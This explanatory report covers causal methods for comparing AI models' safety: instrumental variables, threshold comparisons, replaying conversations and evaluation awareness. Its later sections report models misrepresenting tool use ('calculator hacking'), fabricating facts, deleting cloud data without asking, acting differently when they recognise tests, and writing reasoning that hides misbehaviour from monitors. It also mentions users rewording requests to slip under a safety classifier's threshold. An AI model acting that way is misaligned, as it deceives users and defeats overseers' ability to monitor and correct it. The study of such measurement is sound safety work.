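An instrumental variable influences which treatment people receive but has no other connection with the outcome. In medicine it is often a doctor's preference. For example, to help people stop smoking, some doctors favour the drug varenicline and others favour nicotine replacement, such as patches. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, explain that patients on nicotine replacement tend to be older and more unwell, with poorer mental health, and that medical records often miss these differences. Comparing patients by the treatment they received would therefore make varenicline look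 more effective than it is. Comparing them by their doctor's preference avoids this bias, as long as both kinds of doctor see similar patients.

Researchers usually infer a doctor's preference from what the doctor prescribed to the previous patient. In the smoking data, doctors who had last prescribed varenicline were 24 percentage points more likely to prescribe it to their next patient than doctors who had last prescribed nicotine replacement.

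Let Z be 1 if the doctor prefers varenicline and 0 if not, D be 1 if the patient receives it, and Y be 1 if the patient stops smoking. The Wald ratio estimates the effect of the drug as

[P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0)] / [P(D=1 | Z=1) − P(D=1 | Z=0)]

In an illustration by Walker and colleagues, patients of doctors who prefer varenicline are 10 percentage points more likely to receive the drug and 1 point more likely to stop smoking. The doctor's preference changes the treatment of only 10 patients in 100, so those 10 must account for the one extra person who stops. Varenicline therefore raises the chance of stopping by 0.01 / 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

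The ratio is valid only under three conditions. An AI company's instrument could be load balancing, which moves requests to another model when the first model's servers are full.

| Condition | How a doctor's preference could fail | How load balancing could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the instrument predicts the treatment | The last prescription says little about the next | The software hardly ever moves a request |
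| Independence: the instrument and the outcome have no uncontrolled common cause | Sicker patients seek out certain doctors | Servers fill up in the evening, when conversations are riskier |
| Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment | Doctors who favour one heart drug also prescribe more of another | Full servers slow down replies, and users give up |

Suppose Models A and B have the same incident rates as in the original two-model example, and nobody has labelled the high-risk conversations. In normal hours, Model A handles half of all conversations, including most of the high-risk ones. When Model A's servers are full, the software moves 40% of its conversations to Model B, whatever they are about.

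| Invented figures, per 1,000,000 conversations | Normal hours | Overloaded hours |
|---|---|---|
| Share that Model A handles | 50% | 30% |
| Incidents with either model | 148.8 | 192.4 |

The Wald ratio is (148.8 − 192.4) / (0.5 − 0.3), or −218, so Model A causes 218 fewer incidents per million conversations than Model B would. This matches Model A's true effect on its own traffic. A crude comparison would make Model A look worse than Model B.

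The estimate is the effect on only the conversations that the overload moved, which Walker and colleagues call the local average treatment effect. If the operator protected high-risk conversations and moved 200,000 ordinary ones instead, the ratio would be −2 per 100,000, which is the effect on ordinary work. This interpretation also requires monotonicity, meaning that the instrument never pushes some cases towards a treatment and others away from it. *Physicians prescribing preference as an instrumental variable* (2015) used survey data on how doctors choose treatments and concluded that strict monotonicity is generally not plausible for their preferences. Engineers can check monotonicity more easily for load balancing by reading the software's rules, although some users may respond to a switch by choosing another model themselves.

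Unless researchers assume monotonicity or a substitute, such as an effect that is the same for everyone, they can usually give only a very wide range for the effect.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any other difference between the hours. If overloaded hours would have had 20 extra incidents per million even without the load balancing, the ratio would be −31.8 per 100,000 instead of −21.8. For this reason, Walker and colleagues warn that a bad instrument can produce more bias than ordinary adjustment.

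Instruments also give less precise estimates. With one million conversations in each kind of hour, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 4 to 40 fewer incidents per 100,000. Researchers often check an instrument's strength with the F statistic, which depends on how well the instrument predicts treatment and how much data there is. They consider a value above 10 strong. The instrument in the example would easily exceed 10 because 20% of conversations change models, but researchers would still have only a few hundred incidents from which to estimate the effect.

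An outage would move all conversations away from Model A, but Model B's log would not contain all of them, because some users would wait for Model A to return and others would go to a rival company. *Instrumental variable analysis in the context of dichotomous outcome and exposure* describes a similar instrument in drug research, in which an event changes attitudes to a treatment and researchers compare patients by date. A staged rollout, in which a developer releases a new model to some regions or customers before others, fails as an instrument if those groups face different risks. Walker and colleagues raise the same objection to using distance from a hospital as an instrument, because where people live is related to how well off they are.

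### Comparing requests on either side of a threshold

Many safeguards send every request above a certain risk score to another model. Weighting doesn't work in this case because the two models never answer requests with the same score. Regression discontinuity instead compares requests just above the threshold with requests just below it. If the threshold is 0.80, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably about equally dangerous, but different models answer them. The jump in the incident rate at the threshold is the estimated effect of switching models.

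The key assumption is that nothing else about the requests changes abruptly at the cutoff. The risk can rise with the score, as long as it would have risen smoothly if one model had answered every request.

In newborn care, doctors class babies below 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight and often give them extra care, so researchers can compare the survival of babies just below and just above that line. Rounding can bias the comparison, because staff may record a baby of 1,490 grams as 1,500, and hospitals that round may treat newborns better or worse than hospitals that don't.

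Suppose Model B answers requests that score below 0.80 and Model A answers the rest. Model B's incident rate rises steadily from 0 per 100,000 at a score of 0 to 40 just below the threshold, and Model A's rises steadily from 20 just above the threshold to 60 at a score of 1. If the scores are evenly spread, Model A averages 40 incidents per 100,000 and Model B averages 20. The drop from 40 to 20 at the threshold shows that Model A halves the risk of requests there, even though its average makes it look twice as harmful.

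The estimate applies only near the threshold, which may be far from the dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold of Fable 5's biology classifier so that, as a safety margin, it also blocks requests that are very probably benign. At launch the classifier blocked nearly all biology questions. A comparison at that threshold would therefore have tested Fable 5 and its fallback on school biology and lab results, with few serious incidents to count. The August update moved the threshold closer to requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, so the same analysis would have measured the effect on different kinds of requests before and after the change.

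Users can also move their own requests across the threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that editing a flagged message before trying again often helps. Users who reword a question may be the most determined ones, including the malicious ones. Their edited requests would gather just below the threshold, so an unusual cluster of scores there would be a warning sign. The analyst could reduce the problem by using the score of each user's first attempt and attributing everything that followed to it.

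The threshold may also differ between users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes efforts to refine that model's safeguards using signals of how far an account can be trusted. If trusted accounts have a higher threshold, a request that scores 0.85 could stay with the original model for one user and go to the fallback for another. The analyst would then need to measure each request's distance from the threshold that applied to it.

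Crossing the threshold can also change more than which model answers. A user of Fable 5 sees a notice of the switch, but if they have turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and Opus doesn't answer. If crossing the threshold raises the share of requests that Opus answers by only 80 percentage points, dividing the jump in incidents by 0.8 gives a Wald ratio, with the threshold as the instrument. This assumes that the notice or pause doesn't itself affect incidents.

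### Before-and-after comparisons with a control group

When a company changes its safeguards on a particular day, an analyst can compare incident rates before and after the change. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the analyst also needs a control group that the change did not affect. The estimate is

(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Researchers call this difference-in-differences. The groups can start at different levels of risk, because the subtraction removes any difference that stays constant. The key assumption is that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. In medicine, researchers can compare how much two groups of patients improved after starting different drugs, even if one group was sicker at the start. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference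 methods for comparative effectiveness research* combines this approach with one that uses doctors' prescribing preferences to study two classes of diabetes drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors.

The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier could provide an AI case. Anthropic announced it on August 7, but according to its support page, the update took effect on the company's own products on August 6 and would reach cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry later. Until then, requests on those platforms could serve as a control group.

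| Invented figures: harmful answers per 100,000 biology questions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own products | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Cloud platforms | 20 | 19 | −1 |

The update's estimated effect is −6 − (−1), or 5 fewer harmful answers per 100,000 questions. Suppose 20% of biology questions fell back before the update. An 85% cut, as Anthropic found in its tests, would leave 3%, so the update would have moved 17% of questions from Opus 5 to Fable 5. Dividing 5 by 0.17 gives about 29 fewer harmful answers per 100,000 questions that moved.

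If this comparison fails, it will probably be because the update changed what people asked. Anthropic said healthcare professionals would be able to get more help with clinical tasks. If they brought harder cases to Fable 5, its rate could rise even though it answered each question better than Opus 5 would have. Cloud customers are also mostly businesses, whose questions may follow different trends from those of people asking about their own symptoms.

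Opus 5's whole record would be a poor control group, because the update removed much of its easy biology work. Questions that users sent directly to Opus 5 would be a better one, since Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions. But some users may have chosen Opus 5 to avoid Fable 5's interruptions, then returned to Fable 5 after the update.

The June withdrawal is useful for a different reason. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user, whatever their task. An analyst might compare destructive actions by coding agents between people who lost Fable 5 and people who had only ever used Opus 4.8, both during the suspension and after the relaunch. But Fable 5 returned on different terms, which complicates the comparison between the two periods.

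| Date in 2026 | What changed for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| June 12 | Suspension for all users |
| July 1 | Return on Anthropic's own products, with a new cybersecurity classifier and, on several plans, a limit of half the weekly usage allowance |
| After July 7 | Use on those plans only through usage credits |
| August 6 | Looser biology classifier on Anthropic's own products |

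The model had been public for only three days before the suspension, too short to establish a trend, and its first users were probably enthusiasts trying it out. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the bypass that had prompted the export controls. The classifier also sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. The usage limits may have led people to save Fable 5 for their hardest work, which would raise its crude incident rate. Customers on the cloud platforms also had to wait longer for its return. Constellation Research reports that, around the time of the launch, Anthropic responded to complaints by promising to show users each switch to Opus 4.8.

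A study of the August update could avoid most of these changes by starting its "before" period on July 8, about four weeks before the update. But the biology fallback also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 at some point between the launch and the update, so the analyst would have to find that date and start the period after it. The comparison would not be credible if the treated and control groups were already diverging during those weeks.

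### Users as their own controls

Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at different times. Anything that stays the same about a person, such as age, wealth or long-standing illness, cancels out even if nobody recorded it. These designs need data only on people who had an incident, because people without one add no information about when incidents happen.

A self-controlled case series follows each of these people over a fixed period and compares the incident rate during exposed time with the rate during other time. Researchers used a self-controlled design of this general kind to detect rofecoxib's danger a year earlier than a comparison with past users would have. For an AI case, suppose that 100 users had one incident each over 100 days. Each used Model A on 25 of the days and Model B on 75, and 50 of the incidents happened on Model A days. Half of the incidents fell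 in a quarter of the time, so the rate with Model A is

(50 / 25) / (50 / 75) = 3

times the rate with Model B.

A case-crossover study compares each person's exposure just before an incident with the same person's exposure during an earlier, comparable period. Epidemiologists use it to study triggers, for example to test whether physical exertion brings on heart attacks. Suppose that 90 users had talked to Model A on the day of an incident but not on the same day a week earlier, and that 45 had done the reverse. The estimated ratio is 90 / 45, or 2. Users who talked to Model A on both days or on neither do not affect the result.

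Both designs assume that no short-lived cause, such as a bad week, leads a person to choose a system and also to have an incident. They also suit sudden harms better than slow ones. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months, no clear moment separates exposed from unexposed time.

The case series also assumes that an incident does not change what the person uses afterwards. This is often false for AI incidents. A company whose agent has just deleted a database will probably stop using the agent, and a user upset by a chatbot may switch to another.

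Suppose that two models are equally safe and that 200 users plan to alternate between them for 100 days. Half have one incident with Model A and half have one with Model B, on average halfway through. Users who have an incident with Model A use only Model B afterwards, while the others keep alternating. The first group then spends an average of 25 days on Model A and 75 on Model B, and the second group spends 50 on each. In total, Model A has 100 incidents in 7,500 days of use and Model B has 100 in 12,500. Model A looks about 1.7 times as dangerous because users left it after its incidents.

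Fallbacks can have a similar effect within one conversation. After a flagged request, Fable 5's users stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. The flagged request is a sign of danger, so if we compared the same user's time on the two models, much of the time after trouble began would be counted under Opus.

A case-crossover study avoids the problem of later use because its comparison periods come before the incident, but growth in a model's popularity can bias its result. Suppose Model A causes no harm, but everyone's chance of using it on a given day rises from 20% to 40% over the month between the comparison day and the incident. If use on the two days is unrelated, the ratio will still be (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 2.7. The analyst could correct for this growth by measuring it among users who had no incident.

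### Negative controls

An analyst cannot prove the assumptions behind these designs but can look for evidence against them. One way is to check a negative control outcome, an outcome the treatment cannot affect. For example, a flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths before flu season starts. If vaccinated people are also less likely to die in those months, they must have been healthier already, and at least part of the vaccine's apparent benefit in winter comes from that difference.

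A coding agent likewise cannot affect how often a company's servers failed in the month before the company adopted it. If companies that later chose Agent A had twice as many failures in that month as companies that chose Agent B, their systems were probably more fragile already. The analyst should then distrust a finding that Agent A causes more damage.

An instrument can be checked in a similar way, using groups whose treatment it does not change. Walker and colleagues suggest looking at patients without high blood pressure, such as children, whose doctors favour ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. If those patients also have different outcomes, the doctors must differ in other ways. In the load-balancing example, the equivalent would be conversations that are never moved to another model because the customer has paid for a fixed one. If their incident rate also rises in overloaded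 hours, something besides the choice of model is raising it. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* extends the idea to judging which of two methods is probably less biased.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, used negative controls to examine simulated users. Developers increasingly test products by having a language model play a person, such as a 30-year-old man, and giving different versions of the product to simulated people with the same description. The description only partly specifies the person, and the model fills in the rest from all the text it is given, including the product's replies. A health coach that discusses exercise in technical terms may lead the model to play a serious athlete, while a coach that speaks generally may lead it to play someone less active. Although the test resembles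 a randomised experiment, the two coaches are then talking to different kinds of people.

The researchers gave six language models the age and sex of real survey respondents. In one experiment, the simulated person read one of two leading statements about immigration and then answered a question about immigration policy. In two others, it discussed a book or a film with an assistant that had instructions to praise it or to run it down. The researchers also asked about race, citizenship and political party, which a short conversation cannot change in a real person. They measured the gap between the two groups' answers by the total variation distance:

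TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 0)|

If 50% of one group said they were Democrats, 30% Republicans and 20% independents, and the shares in the other group were 30%, 50% and 20%, the distance would be 0.2.

Before any correction, the answers differed substantially between the versions for most combinations of model and experiment. In the film experiment, the two oldest and smallest models showed very little difference. Lin and colleagues think this may be because those models are worse at inferring what a person is like from context. Adding details about each simulated person often reduced the difference. Details closely related to the question, such as views on border security, usually did so, while general details such as region, income and education at first increased the difference for several models. The measured effect of the leading statement or the assistant also changed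 as the researchers added details, so the drift had probably distorted the original results.

Chance accounts for some of the distance. Most models gave 30 answers for each simulated person and version. At that sample size, two sets of yes-or-no answers would differ by about 0.10 on average even if yes and no were equally likely in both. Gemini 3 Flash gave only five answers, which raises the average difference to about 0.25. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that small samples inflate the measure.

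Some of their controls are better than others. Race is a good one, but the survey experiment also asked how much priority the government should give to terrorism, and one of the leading statements mentioned national security. Reading that statement could change a real person's answer too. The opposite problem arose with books, where questions about race and politics sometimes showed little drift even while the measured effect kept changing. A negative control detects a hidden difference only if the difference affects it, so little drift in a badly chosen control is weak evidence that no hidden difference exists.

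### The E-value

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden factor can still calculate how strong it would need to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe the factor by two ratios. One is how many times it raises the risk of the outcome, and the other is how many times more common it is in one group than in the other. If these are R₁ and R₂, the factor can change the observed risk ratio by at most

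B = R₁ × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

Their example is a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study did not adjust for smoking. If smoking raised the risk fourfold and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 8 / 5, or 1.6. The ratio could fall to 2.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.4, so under these assumptions smoking could not explain the whole difference.

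The E-value is the answer when both ratios are equal and just large enough to explain away the result. Setting R₁ = R₂ = E and B equal to the observed ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1/RR instead. In the formula study, the E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of its confidence interval.

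In the two-model example, Model A's crude incident rate was 2.74 times Model B's. The E-value is 2.74 + √(2.74 × 1.74), or 4.9. An analyst who did not know about high-risk conversations might doubt that a hidden factor could both raise the risk almost fivefold and be almost five times as common with Model A.

The real factor is much stronger. High-risk conversations have 100 times the incident rate of ordinary ones, and they make up 10% of Model A's traffic and 1% of Model B's, so they are 10 times as common. The maximum bias is therefore

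B = 100 × 10 / (100 + 10 − 1) = 9.2

Dividing 2.74 by 9.2 gives 0.30, so with a factor this strong, Model A could be less than a third as harmful as Model B. The true ratio is 0.5. The formula gives a worst case, and the actual bias depends on how common the factor is.

More data would make the wrong conclusion look more secure without correcting it. With 218 incidents for Model A and about 80 for Model B, the crude ratio is 2.74, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 3.5, and the E-value for the interval's lower end is about 3.7. A hundred times as many conversations would narrow the interval around 2.74 and bring that E-value closer to 4.9.

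Researchers often report E-values without asking which hidden factors are plausible. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) discusses a review by Blum and colleagues of 87 articles that used the measure. Only 34 named specific factors that the study had not adjusted for, and 33 gave the E-value for the main estimate but not for the confidence interval. Researchers may also be more likely to report an E-value when it is large. Ignoring unmeasured confounding is no better, and 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss it at all.

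Fixed cutoffs are especially misleading. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. A risk ratio of only 1.04 reaches that value. By that standard, the two-model example would count as proof that the safer model was more dangerous.

VanderWeele and Mathur set no cutoffs for the E-value. They recommend naming the likely hidden factors and comparing the E-value with the strength of similar factors that researchers have measured. They add that if several important factors are missing, even a large E-value provides little evidence.

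The driving studies show why the comparison is necessary.

| Comparison | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and manual driving, adjusted for road type | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Tesla's FSD and manual driving, with the same mix of roads | 0.51 | 3.3 |
| Model A and Model B, crude (invented) | 2.74 | 4.9 |
| Waymo and human drivers, injury crashes matched on location and time | 0.18 | 10.6 |

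A modest difference in traffic or weather could explain Autopilot's remaining advantage. To explain Waymo's, a hidden factor would need to be stronger than the weekend night-time risk, which was at most about six times the average. The researchers had already taken that risk into account. The invented comparison has a higher E-value than FSD's, but its result is still in the wrong direction. In conversations, a hidden factor could plausibly raise risk 100-fold, and a router may deliberately send nearly all such cases to one model.

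## Replaying conversations through other models, and random assignment

Replay avoids the problem of hidden risk factors by giving two models the same conversation. Because a conversation is text, an operator can copy it, delete one model's reply and have another model answer the same message. Anything about the user that is missing from the log is then the same for both replies. Medicine has no equivalent, because even in a crossover trial, where each patient takes one drug and then the other, the first drug may have changed the patient before the second one starts.

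For that one reply, the operator can see both potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), if a grader can judge the outcome from the reply. The operator still doesn't know what the user would have done after reading the other reply.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. If Y is the model already in use and X is the candidate, the procedure that Williams and colleagues describe has five steps:

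1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often X's responses show it. That share is the forecast.
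5. After release, run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the results.

The count can be used as a forecast because the sampling is uniform. OpenAI also tests models on hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail on those prompts far more often than in ordinary use.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues' 1.3 million conversations came from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, from hateful content to false claims about finished work, and made similar forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved their method and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

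Replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, replay's advantage shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

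OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and real rates across all 60 forecasts. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come with a forecast of about 15 or 7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, and any forecasts that were higher for common misbehaviour than for rare would correlate well with them.

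A tougher comparison is with a forecast that simply repeats the previous model's rates. To score the two, Williams and colleagues used

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast and K is the number of incidents in N real responses. The score is lower when the outcome is less surprising given the forecast. Replay had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The same proportional error costs more in a common category than in a rare one, so the first three rows below largely determined the result.

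| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Replay correctly predicted that the rate of false statements about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed.

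Real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and in 8 of those categories replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate was. Looking only at these 11 favours replay, because using the previous model's rate as a forecast assumes no change, which is bound to be inaccurate when the change is large. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change this much.

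After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their comparison figures, including a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes weakened the results for replay in both comparisons. Replay still beat rates estimated from the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat this as confirmation because the corrections came after the results.

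Evidence for the third step, the search for new misbehaviour, comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that release.

### Separating changed conversations from imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separate the two errors by replaying the released model on its own conversations. They write X→Y for model X answering prefixes from Y's conversations. If r(X→Y) is the misbehaviour rate in that replay and r(X) is X's real rate after release, then

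r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]

The first factor on the right compares results for the same model in the same replay environment on different conversations, so it captures the effect of any change in settings, including deployment selection. In the second factor, the model and the conversations are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the replay environment, such as a search tool that returns different results than it did originally.

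The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, X→X gives 10 and X→Y gives 15. The environment halves the rate and the older conversations then raise it by half, so the forecast of 15 is only a quarter too low. An operator who looked only at the total error would overestimate how faithful the replay is.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, instead of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software used to generate responses and the software behind the live product, which they have since fixed.

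Nobody can calculate r(X→X) until X is in use, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) checks the replay environment with the older model. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates that differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2. To predict the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI compared r(X→Y) with r(Y→Y), both of which come from replay. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. It would not cancel if, for example, the replayed browser was unrealistic and only one of the models used it often.

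A buyer could also use this comparison to choose between the two models, because only the model differs. OpenAI found that both models produced about the same amount of disallowed content on average. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

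OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. Freezing a forecast is of little use unless the developer also keeps a working copy of the method that produced it.

### Why selection can still spoil a forecast

The 2.5-fold figure comes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two successive reasoning models in ChatGPT. Most people who used GPT-5.4 had probably used GPT-5.2 for similar things, so we can infer little from the result about a model that moves to a new product, or about two companies' models that attract different users.

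In the invented example of Models A and B, high-risk conversations make up 10% of Model A's traffic and 1% of Model B's. Replaying Model A on Model B's conversations would give 3.98 incidents per 100,000. Model A's real rate is 21.8, so the forecast would be more than five times too low, even with a perfect replay environment. But Model B's rate on the same conversations is 7.96, so the replay would correctly show that Model A is half as harmful. Replay removes deployment selection from a comparison of two models, though a forecast of one model's crude rate still depends on who will use that model.

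Users may also bring harder tasks to a more capable model, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the models' instructions. The researchers suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

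The logs leave out some settings, such as payments if users have never been able to let the chatbot make them. Very rare failures are missing too, and OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. Researchers could replay more of the risky prefixes and give each less weight in the total, but this would find only failures that the old prefixes can provoke.

### One reply at a time

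Each replay covers a single response, and another model wrote the earlier turns. In the earlier example, Model A's first replies left 2% of users in crisis and Model B's left 6%, but the two models were equally safe from then on. If an operator replays Model A on the second turns of Model B's conversations, 6% of the users will already be in crisis, and both models will have 394 incidents per 100,000. Model A would have had 198 with its own users. The replay does not account for the crises Model A would have avoided.

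In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for the categories they track, in which a grader judges one response at a time, but less so for harms that build up over a conversation. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, and Lin and colleagues found that simulated users can start behaving like different kinds of people depending on the replies they receive.

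Replay also discards the user's reaction, which can be the best evidence that something went wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one case, a user asked in ambiguous terms for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only after the user ran the code and complained. A grader who saw the conversation only up to the code might have missed it.

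### Agents that act on files and servers

An agent's next step depends on things outside the conversation, such as project files or a server's response. The operator usually cannot recreate all of these as they were. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network services. The researchers then had a judge model compare a real and a simulated continuation of each task and pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of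 these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original record helps less when the new model takes a very different approach to the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks, each replayed through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's rate was 0.47 times Sol's, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if the flags are independent. OpenAI points out that this comparison avoids the confounding that would affect monitoring of real use.

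Detection bias is still possible. The monitor relies on the reasoning a model writes before acting, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as reliably as Sol's, that could explain the whole difference. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, so the bias is probably smaller for those than for deception.

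### Whether models can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

| Share of GPT-5.2 conversations or tasks | Real use | Replay | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
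| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how others will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Real conversations rarely contain such signs, but the copy still misclassified 5% of them, in many cases because users were informally testing the chatbot or had pasted in their homework.

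Replayed agent tasks have done less well on this measure. In the Astra study, 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks and 2.8% of Sol's contained reasoning that showed evaluation awareness, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed this awareness in its reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check helps, but it selects tasks by what the models wrote after the replay began, so the remaining tasks may not be typical. It also misses cases where a model recognised the test but didn't write that down.

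### Replay by outside researchers

Researchers outside AI companies cannot use private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who received free access in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5-series models. The misbehavior rates in the replays differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on the WildChat replays were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

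*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agents, such as false statements about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

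A public collection of conversations is most useful for comparing companies, because every model can answer the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers caution that both methods may mainly detect ordinary faults, such as overconfidence, and that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

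### Random assignment

Replaying a conversation through another model yields only that model's reply. To find out what happens to users afterwards, an operator has to give different models to different people, and it can assign the models at random.

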